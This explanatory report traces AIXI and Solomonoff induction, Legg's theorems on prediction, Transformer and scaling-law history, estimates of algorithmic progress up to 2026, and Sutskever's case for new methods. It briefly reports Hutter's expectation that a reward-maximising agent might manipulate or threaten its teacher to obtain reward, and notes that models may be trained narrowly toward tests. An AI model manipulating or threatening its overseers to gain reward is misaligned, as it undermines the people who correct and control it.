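AIXI is incomputable because it is built on Solomonoff induction, which is itself incomputable. Hutter called this AIXI's major drawback. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), he also defined a computable version that considers only programs of at most l bits and gives each one time t per cycle. Each cycle still takes time of the order of t × 2^l. For programs of 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, 2^l is roughly 10^301.

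The equation does not account for human values, even if it is a complete theory of intelligence in Hutter's sense. The agent receives its reward from outside as a number, and Hutter expected that such an agent might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more. The equation also treats the agent as separate from the world it predicts, but any real machine is part of that world.

### An approximation that learned simple games

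Veness, Hutter and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI by replacing the two parts that make it impossible to run. For planning, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones instead of examining them all. For learning, they replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of decision trees, each of which predicts the next bit of experience from up to 96 of the most recent bits. Context tree weighting efficiently averages the predictions of all these trees and, like Solomonoff's method, gives simpler trees more weight.

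They tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In Tiger, for instance, the agent chooses between two doors, gaining 10 points if it finds gold and losing 100 if it finds a tiger. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and gives the right answer 85% of the time. The table shows what the agent needed for near-optimal play on eight of the problems. Scores can't be compared between problems because the rewards are on different scales.

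| Game | Cycles of experience | Seconds of search per action | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
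| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In Kuhn poker, the agent reached the best possible average of 1/18, or about 0.056, to within rounding. It matched or beat two rival learning programs on these games. The ninth problem was a version of Pacman in which the agent sensed only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

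The agent was general in that the same program learned all nine problems, but the problems were easy. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a cruder planner, the scores barely changed except in Extended Tiger, where the average fell from 3.97 to −0.97. They also wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, because its trees were too simple a model of the world. Hutter hoped in 2012 that a variant would learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error. Programs such as MuZero later learned dozens of Atari games, but they used neural networks instead of the trees.

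It is also hard to credit AIXI with the parts that worked, because researchers had found both without it. Monte Carlo tree search had already succeeded in computer Go, and context tree weighting came from data compression. Veness and colleagues did get useful guidance from the theory on what the two parts were for and how to combine them.

### Legg's theorem on prediction

Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* showed that theorists had little hope of finding a computable predictor nearly as elegant and general as Solomonoff's. Legg was then writing a doctoral thesis on Hutter's theory.

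He measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor by the length of the shortest program that implements it. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. His main theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The proof goes as follows:

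1. Take any computable predictor and write a program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of its prediction. If the predictor expects 0, the program writes 1.
2. The predictor is wrong about every symbol of the resulting sequence, so it never learns it.
3. The program consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.
4. If the predictor can learn everything up to complexity n, this sequence must be more complex than n. The predictor must then be nearly that complex too.

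No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes a fundamental conflict between two computability demands on universal predictors and credits the philosopher Hilary Putnam with pointing it out earlier.

Legg also proved that any consistent formal system rich enough to express claims about predictors has a limit on n, beyond which it cannot be used to prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, even though such predictors exist. Otherwise, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one for n = 1,000,000, and then output the predictor. Apart from a fixed amount of code, the program would only need to contain the number n, which takes about 20 bits. A short program would then have produced a predictor whose complexity is about a million bits, which is a contradiction.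 Legg estimated that the limit is about 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and machine.

Legg concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour." This supports people who expect engineering to matter most, but less strongly than it first appears, because the theorem is about predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity. Legg also showed that the sequences responsible for the difficulty are practically impossible to compute. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps, although that predictor would be hopelessly slow. An AI that runs a company or designs a drug doesn't have to predict sequences that nothing in its surroundings could generate.

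A complex predictor does not need a complex theory. A short training procedure can turn a large body of text into a network with billions of weights, and most of the network's complexity comes from the text. Someone might still discover such a procedure through mathematics. Legg's theorems count against a more ambitious plan, in which theorists write down a very general predictor and prove how general it is before anyone runs it.

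### Whether AIXI influenced later AI

Hutter defended AIXI as a "gold standard" that practical programs should aim for. He thought AI research had suffered from having no agreed definition of intelligence, and compared his work to the formal definitions that helped people make progress on energy and infinity. Veness and colleagues made the more modest claim that AIXI defines the best behavior when computation is unlimited, and so can guide the design of real algorithms.

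The theory also gave an early reason to value text prediction. In 2006 Hutter launched a contest to compress part of Wikipedia, on the grounds that compressing well is closely related to predicting well and ultimately to acting intelligently. If a predictor gives the next symbol a probability of 1/8, that symbol can be stored in 3 bits, while a probability of 1/2 reduces this to 1 bit. A language model's loss therefore measures, up to a change of units, how far the model could compress its text. Hutter's contest rewarded reducing almost the same quantity that developers spent billions of dollars to reduce years later.

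Legg, who worked on AIXI, co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and David Silver, who co-wrote the paper on the 2009 approximation, led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. The theory plausibly affected what they considered worth building, but their careers are weak evidence of where a system's design came from. Nobody derived a leading AI system from the AIXI equation, and neither the equation nor the 2009 agent includes neural networks.

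### Universal prediction in trained networks

Recent research has connected Solomonoff induction to neural networks. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, trained networks on data generated by universal Turing machines, hoping that exposure to so many kinds of pattern would lead the networks to approximate Solomonoff's method. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that transformers, the type of network used in language models, did better on this data than the alternatives, but did worse on sequences of unfamiliar lengths.

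Li and Teng (2026) explain in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* why the approach could work. Suppose a developer repeatedly picks a data source at random, with probability equal to its prior weight, and trains a network to predict the source's output. The predictor with the lowest possible average loss weights each source by its prior and by how well it fits the data so far. If the sources include every computable process and the weights are roughly 2^(−length), that predictor is Solomonoff's.

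Real networks don't reach the lowest possible loss, and Li and Teng calculated how much error this can add. If a network's loss is η bits above the minimum, its extra squared error, averaged over all sources, is at most about 0.69η. But on a single source with prior weight w, the extra error can be on the order of η/w. With η = 0.01, that is around 10 for a source with weight 1/1,024 and around 80 for one with weight 1/8,192. A network could therefore do very well on benchmarks but badly in a rare situation, which matters to anyone seeking assurances about safety.

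Whether existing language models approximate Solomonoff induction is a separate and more disputed question. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove that they do. However, their proof builds the model's billions of weights into the universal machine, so the weights add nothing to the length of a program. This is mathematically valid because changing machines alters program lengths by at most a constant. But here the constant is billions of bits, so most of the complexity that Solomonoff's method is supposed to penalize goes uncounted. The title of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states the opposite view. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) takes an intermediate position, finding no general mathematical equivalence but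 a useful starting point for thinking about prediction.

Most of this work explains networks that engineers had already built, much as thermodynamics explained steam engines after they were in use. The data from universal Turing machines is a possible exception, because the theory led to something new to try. Li and Teng's results give a reason to think that mixing such data with real text could improve predictions on important kinds of task. If it made leading models substantially better, Solomonoff's theory would have contributed directly to building them, about sixty years after he published it.

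## How language models were made, 2017 to 2026

Developers built today's language models without Solomonoff's theory, though it may contribute in future. Most of the models' ability comes from a 2017 network design, measurements in 2020 and 2022 that showed how to enlarge it, and a training method that reached the public in 2024.

### The Transformer

Until 2017, most leading language systems were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads text one token at a time, updating a fixed-size memory as it goes. By the end of a long passage, that memory has to hold everything useful from the beginning. The chip also can't start on one token until it has finished the previous one.

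In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and six colleagues, most of them at Google, dropped the running memory. In their design, the Transformer, each token draws information directly from the others through an operation called attention:

1. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value.
2. To judge how relevant token B is to token A, it multiplies A's query by B's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results.
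3. It divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the lists, and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. Token A receives the average of all the values, using those weights.

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0 after the division, the first gets a weight of 88% and the second 12%. A Transformer repeats this in many layers, and in a language model each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. A layer's output for one token doesn't depend on its outputs for the others, so during training a chip can process a whole passage at once. The larger model in the paper trained for three and a half days on eight chips, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, and beat every earlier published result on a standard test of English-to-German translation.

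The transformer was an empirical idea. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks since 2014, and the new step was to try attention without the recurrence. Some mathematics helped. If the d entries of each query and key are independent and typically about 1 in size, the attention scores are typically about √d, so dividing by √d keeps them in a range where training works. But no theorem implied that the design would beat an LSTM, and the contribution note in "Attention Is All You Need" credits one author with testing "countless" variants. Later refinements often had even less theory behind them. In 2020, Noam Shazeer introduced SwiGLU, a component that many current models use. He offered no explanation for its success and credited "divine benevolence."

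### Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between more parameters and more data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured this trade-off in a 2020 paper on scaling laws. They concluded that, for compute C, the number of parameters should grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. The same year, OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train on 300 billion tokens.

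Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind repeated earlier scaling experiments in 2022 with more than 400 models and found that, as compute increases, parameters and training data should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on nearly every test than Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with about the same compute but four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data.

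Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, derive formulas for the difference between the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules. For a budget of 10²⁴ operations, the Kaplan rule gives a model with 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule gives 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, and leaves a reducible error of about 0.22 instead of 0.34. A developer who followed the Chinchilla rule could match the Kaplan result with about an eighteenth of the compute. At 10²¹ operations, the rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.8, so its advantage grows with scale.

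Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake to small models, a group of parameters left out of the count, and a training setting kept the same at every size. The mistake was corrected through better experiments, not a theorem. Theorists have since proposed reasons why loss follows a power law, most of which involve the structure of the data.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning and reported that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used or the details of the method.

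DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a method of its own in January 2025. It started from DeepSeek-V3, a pre-trained Transformer of a type called mixture-of-experts, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The reinforcement learning for the first version, R1-Zero, went roughly as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question whose result a program can check, such as a mathematics problem.
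2. The program gives each answer a reward, mainly for a correct result.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. It then adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less.

If one of four answers is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Nobody showed R1-Zero how to reason, but as training continued, its answers grew longer and began to include checks of earlier work, and its score on the same olympiad exam rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

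If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds 1% of the time produces at least one correct answer in about 15% of groups of 16, while one that succeeds 20% of the time does so in 97%. The method therefore needs a base model that is already fairly good. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND estimate. The extra training for R1 took only about 5% as many chip-hours.

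Reasoning models combined an empirical idea with a great deal of earlier scaling. The rule for adjusting the weights came from theory. Mathematicians had proved the basic results about such rules by the 1990s, but those proofs did not show that long chains of reasoning would appear. DeepSeek also reported failed attempts to use a learned judge that scored each step of an answer and Monte Carlo tree search, which had worked very well in Go.

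### The size of the groups

| Step | Authors | Main kind of work | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 8 | Empirical idea | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Kaplan scaling laws, 2020 | 10 | Measurement to guide scaling | 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3) |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 22 | Measurement to guide scaling | 6 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | About 200 | Empirical idea and scaling | 3 × 10²⁴ (base model) |

"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, close to the nine mathematicians in the remark attributed to Salamon, and people who expected a small group to matter can fairly point to it. But the eight were trying to improve machine translation, not work out what intelligence is, and their company supplied the chips, the data and much of the code. Their design became important for general AI after other people had used more than 10,000 times as much compute on it.

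### The Bitter Lesson and an objection

In 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods that can use more computation, above all search and learning, overtake programs with human knowledge built in. Building in knowledge of chess or speech brings a quick gain, he wrote, but the program then stops improving, while computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton said this had happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He wanted researchers to build programs that can make discoveries instead of building in what people have already discovered.

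The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. The networks that transformed image recognition were convolutional, so their designers had built in the fact that a cat is still a cat in another corner of the picture. People had also collected and labeled the training images.

Brooks's objection matters because people often cite Sutton's essay as an argument for scaling alone. LSTMs and Transformers are both general learning methods with almost no grammar built in, so Sutton's argument gives little reason to prefer one to the other. If the Transformer makes far better use of the same compute, researchers still had to invent it. Sutton would probably agree, since he has come to think that language models lack a method they need.

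### What the new methods were worth

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared hundreds of published models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. A gain that large suggests a steady supply of good ideas, and Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find them.

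The first experiments were ablations, in which a researcher undoes one improvement at a time and measures how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. The test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU in place of an older activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer way of encoding word order | 1.44 |
| Rescaling numbers before the attention step, not after | 1.87 |
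| Newer rule for adjusting the weights (AdamW) | 1.67 |
| Choice of schedule for the size of the adjustments | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from an LSTM to an early Transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7 times. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, the gain was only 7.9 times. For four changes made since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33 times. They attribute the shortfall to swapping one part at a time, which exaggerates the value of each new part because the old part doesn't suit the rest of the model. Similarly, a Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

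All these gains apply at a loss of 5.3, where a model gives the correct token an average probability of about 0.5%. To see what happens in better models, the researchers trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and fitted a scaling law to each family. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for one without the four later changes, and 0.067 for the LSTM, so replacing the LSTM raised the exponent far more than the later changes did. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at a reducible error of 3.4, and 29 times as much at 2.5.

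Given these exponents, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The ratio of LSTM to Transformer compute therefore grows as C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. These figures count only arithmetic operations, so they omit the Transformer's further advantage of using more of a modern chip's capacity than an LSTM does.

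### Dividing up a gain of 3,360 times

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale they could account for a total 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
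| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two rows depend on scale. Their product is 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300, which is 88% of 3,360 on a logarithmic scale. "Everything else" includes a factor of two for mixture-of-experts, which the team took from other people's papers.

The shares have to be calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. Otherwise, a factor's share would depend on when the developer adopted it. "Everything else" would seem to account for 61% of the gain if adopted last, when it raises the total from about 1,300 to 3,360, but almost none if adopted first, when it raises the total from 1 to 2.6. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each factor gets the same share in any order. The drawback is that the 12% share for "everything else" sounds negligible, even though a factor of 2.6 on a billion-dollar training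 run is worth a lot of money.

On these figures, a single change of architecture in 2017 contributed far more than all the later refinements combined. That fits Yudkowsky's expectation of a few large insights better than Hanson's expectation of many small ones, although the 2017 change came from trial and error rather than a theory of intelligence. It contributed so much only because developers kept adding compute.

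### Why the largest developers gain most

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods produced a total gain of only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations, compared with about 32-fold from a decade of ordinary improvements in computer hardware. A university group on a small budget has therefore gained less from a decade of ideas than from cheaper chips, while a company at the frontier has seen a gain of thousands-fold from the same published ideas.

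Small tests can also miss methods whose advantages appear only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so easily at current compute budgets that somebody would soon notice. On this argument, more compute partly replaces insight by making good ideas obvious.

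Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that whether the richest developers keep their lead depends on the measure. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up, because better methods and cheaper chips bring every developer closer to the limit. The gap can last or keep growing on a measure without an upper limit, such as the length of task a model can complete reliably.

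### How far to trust the result

A Transformer with 29 million parameters takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train at 40 tokens per parameter. The 3,360 figure applies to a budget about 65,000 times larger, so a small error in an exponent can change it greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the curves to their measured values at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The size of the gain is therefore very uncertain, but scale-dependent changes accounted for most of it in every variation they tried.

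The choice of baseline could also matter. The baseline was an LSTM with one layer, which did better than two layers at every size tested. But few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, while the field spent years learning to scale Transformers. If LSTMs had been studied as much, their scaling curve might be steeper, and the Transformer's advantage would shrink. Any total also depends on which model the comparison starts from. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers seems to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but shows a constant factor of two and no annual growth when compared with ordinary Transformers.

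The earlier estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger than 3,360. Some of the difference could come from better training data, which the experiments did not test, from improved ways of splitting text into tokens, or from many small innovations that nobody measured. The earlier estimate may also be too high. Whitfill argued in 2025 that models with more compute also tend to have better methods, and that correcting for this could lower the estimate about tenfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the earlier work, mostly accepted the new study's main point about scale.

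Forethought thinks the study may understate how much depends on scale. It cites two papers in which the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. These estimates are far apart, but both are well above the factor of two in the decomposition. Reinforcement learning for reasoning probably depends on scale too, since it needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek found some evidence for this. A model with 32 billion parameters did much worse when DeepSeek applied this kind of reinforcement learning to it directly than when it was trained to imitate R1's answers. But nobody has measured the gain from reinforcement learning across a range of compute budgets.

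### Did scaling produce the methods that suit it?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper on whether AI could speed up its own development, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set out an extreme version of the view that better methods would stop helping if compute stopped growing. In their model, capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. If T is stuck at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect.

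They then offer another explanation of the same evidence. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their field was scaling up. If compute had stayed scarce, they would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. They would have looked for ways to get more out of small training runs, and might have found some. In that case, a limit on compute would change the direction of research but not necessarily stop it.

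The Transformer's history gives this explanation some support. Its inventors emphasized that it ran well in parallel and trained quickly, which are useful qualities when chips are plentiful. But the Transformer was also better by a factor of about eight at the smallest scale that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so laboratories with little compute would have had reason to want it too. The two explanations differ mainly over what would have happened without the growth in compute, which experiments on existing methods cannot settle.

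### Other estimates of the yearly rate

A total factor of 3,360 over eleven years is a factor of about 2.1 a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress by test scores instead of loss. Their method places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale (a benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks). A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they could compare models that had no benchmark in common.

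Comparing models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes helps separate the effect of methods from that of compute. Across three such families, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The most capable models also gained 0.297 a year beyond what their compute explained, equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the relationship between capability and compute differed greatly among the three families, so the plausible range for this yearly factor is 1 to 50.

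Two other estimates differ even more. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds progress of about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) bases its estimate on the models that reach each level of capability with the least training compute.

| Estimate | What it measures | Factor per year |
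|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training as compute grows, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Earlier estimate of 22,000 times | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark capability | 6 (range 1–50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16–60 |

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. The two highest include post-training, which can greatly improve test scores without lowering pre-training loss. A later developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, so the cost of catching up may fall much faster than the cost of getting there first. Still, Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale, because they had too little data to test this. If that assumption is false, no single yearly rate applies to both small and large laboratories.

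### Capability in October 2026

Epoch AI, the research group behind the 22,000 estimate, uses the same benchmark method for its Capabilities Index. Its page *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 142.3 for o1 (December 2024) and 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025). Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts OpenAI's latest flagship at 167. The highest score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. The speed-up began a few months before o1, so reasoning models can't have started it. But Ho and colleagues found that every model that set a record in the year after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

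A rough calculation can divide the latest gain between compute and methods. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so the 17-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra would have taken about 14 times the compute with unchanged methods. If training compute kept growing at its long-run rate of four to five times a year, it accounted for a factor of about five in those 13 months, and better methods accounted for the remaining factor of three. Outsiders can't check this because there are few reliable figures for training compute since 2024.

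ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%. The foundation reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, and in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) it reported 62.7% for Astra on the foundation's standard setup. Scores rose steeply in six months, while training compute would have only about doubled at its usual rate of growth.

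On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a second setup, in which OpenAI's software managed what the model kept in view as it played. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Both runs used the same underlying model, so the extra 37 points came from the software around it. Scaling laws for training do not account for this kind of engineering.

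## The case for a new method in 2025 and 2026

Progress like this did not convince everyone that language models could become advanced AI. In 2025 and 2026 several prominent researchers argued that some essential method was missing, and investors gave them billions of dollars to look for it.

### The AAAI survey

Many academic researchers had similar doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report by 24 experienced researchers and a survey of its wider community. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

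The survey had 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025). Academia was the main affiliation for 67%, and 19% worked in corporate research. About a fifth were students. AAAI aimed the survey at its whole community, and respondents selected themselves. They also chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, but only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the questions on AGI also drew 31%, the 76% would represent about 110 people.

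The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so respondents had seen at most about six months of reasoning models. Some may have counted these models as a current approach and others as a new one.

The result is good evidence that many academics did not expect scaling to be enough, but it shows little about what they expected instead. Someone would answer "unlikely" whether they thought language models needed one extra component or wanted to start again from nothing. Respondents also weren't asked whether the missing part would come from theory or experiment, or whether a small group could supply it.

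Other answers suggest that many respondents had in mind a fairly old idea, symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and logic, as much of early AI did. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic. About 77% rated it very important to combine learning with reasoning. But only 23.7% thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, so most were not asking for mathematical rigor.

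Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report, came closer to asking for theory. He says in TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute* that the huge investments in scaling always seemed misplaced to him because nobody made a comparable effort to understand the systems. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) drew on roundtables with AI researchers in the same months, but it presents only its authors' ideas, so it is not evidence for or against the 76% figure.

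### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he divided recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years.

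In the age of research, people tried things and looked for interesting results. Then GPT-3 and the scaling laws gave companies a recipe to follow, which was a much safer way to spend money than telling researchers to go and discover something. Sutskever thinks this recipe will run out of data, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He therefore expects a return to research, this time with very large computers.

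The doubt about a hundredfold increase is a judgment, since scaling laws predict a model's loss but not its capabilities. The research he describes is a search for empirical ideas rather than theory.

His main complaint is that models generalize "dramatically worse than people", meaning they apply much less of what they learn to new situations. Models do very well on hard tests, yet he describes one that fixes a bug by introducing a second, then brings back the first when the user complains. One possible reason for the gap is that developers choose reinforcement learning material with those tests in mind. He imagines two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever likens models to the first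 student, but with even more practice on an even narrower range of problems.

Sutskever infers that people have a better general way of learning than current AI models, because they need less practice even in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically. He thinks a machine could probably learn this way too, and has ideas about how, but would not discuss them in public. He accepts that evolution explains the advantage in vision and movement, and he thinks a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because human eyesight is so good. He also admits that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to copy.

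The inference is plausible but uncertain. People invented programming languages and mathematical notation and kept the versions they could learn, so human skill at these subjects may partly reflect how well the subjects suit human learners. Sutskever also gives no measurement of how much worse the models are. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games, rose steeply in 2026, which is some later evidence against him. But the test does not measure how much data a model needed before it saw the games, and models' need for data is part of his complaint.

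Sutskever distinguishes the missing principle from methods that save compute. One such method is a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong, but a model in simple reinforcement learning may take thousands of steps before it gets any feedback. With a value function, the model could learn after 1,000 steps that a direction was hopeless. DeepSeek had tried a learned judge of intermediate steps without success, but Sutskever expects deep learning to manage it eventually. He thinks developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly. That would make it a compute-equivalent gain. He seems to expect better generalization to go further and produce abilities that current methods would not reach with any amount of compute.

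He later clarified that he expects scaling to keep bringing improvements without stalling, but thinks "something important" will still be missing, The Decoder (2025) reports. The first prediction has held up so far. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how its pre-training perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, had improved over time.

The clarification makes his claim harder to test, because rising benchmark scores no longer count against it. A better test is the system he wants to build, which could learn any job, like a brilliant 15-year-old who doesn't know much yet. He expects a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. It might not count as advanced AI at first, since it would still have to acquire its skills. A language model could also become advanced AI without learning the way a person does, so Sutskever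 could be right about what is missing but wrong that advanced AI requires it.

### Safe Superintelligence

In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to look for this kind of method. The company plans to build a single product, a safe AI that exceeds human intelligence, and in the interview Sutskever described it as squarely an "age of research" company. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 similar research-first companies founded within two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, an average of about $800 million each. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and just over half had published any code.

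Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that SSI has just over 50 employees, in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. But it had raised $7 billion by August 2026, or nearly $140 million per employee, though Singh gives a total of $8 billion.

When Patel interviewed Sutskever, SSI had raised $3 billion. Patel pointed out that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that larger companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. He thought SSI had enough compute to prove its ideas correct.

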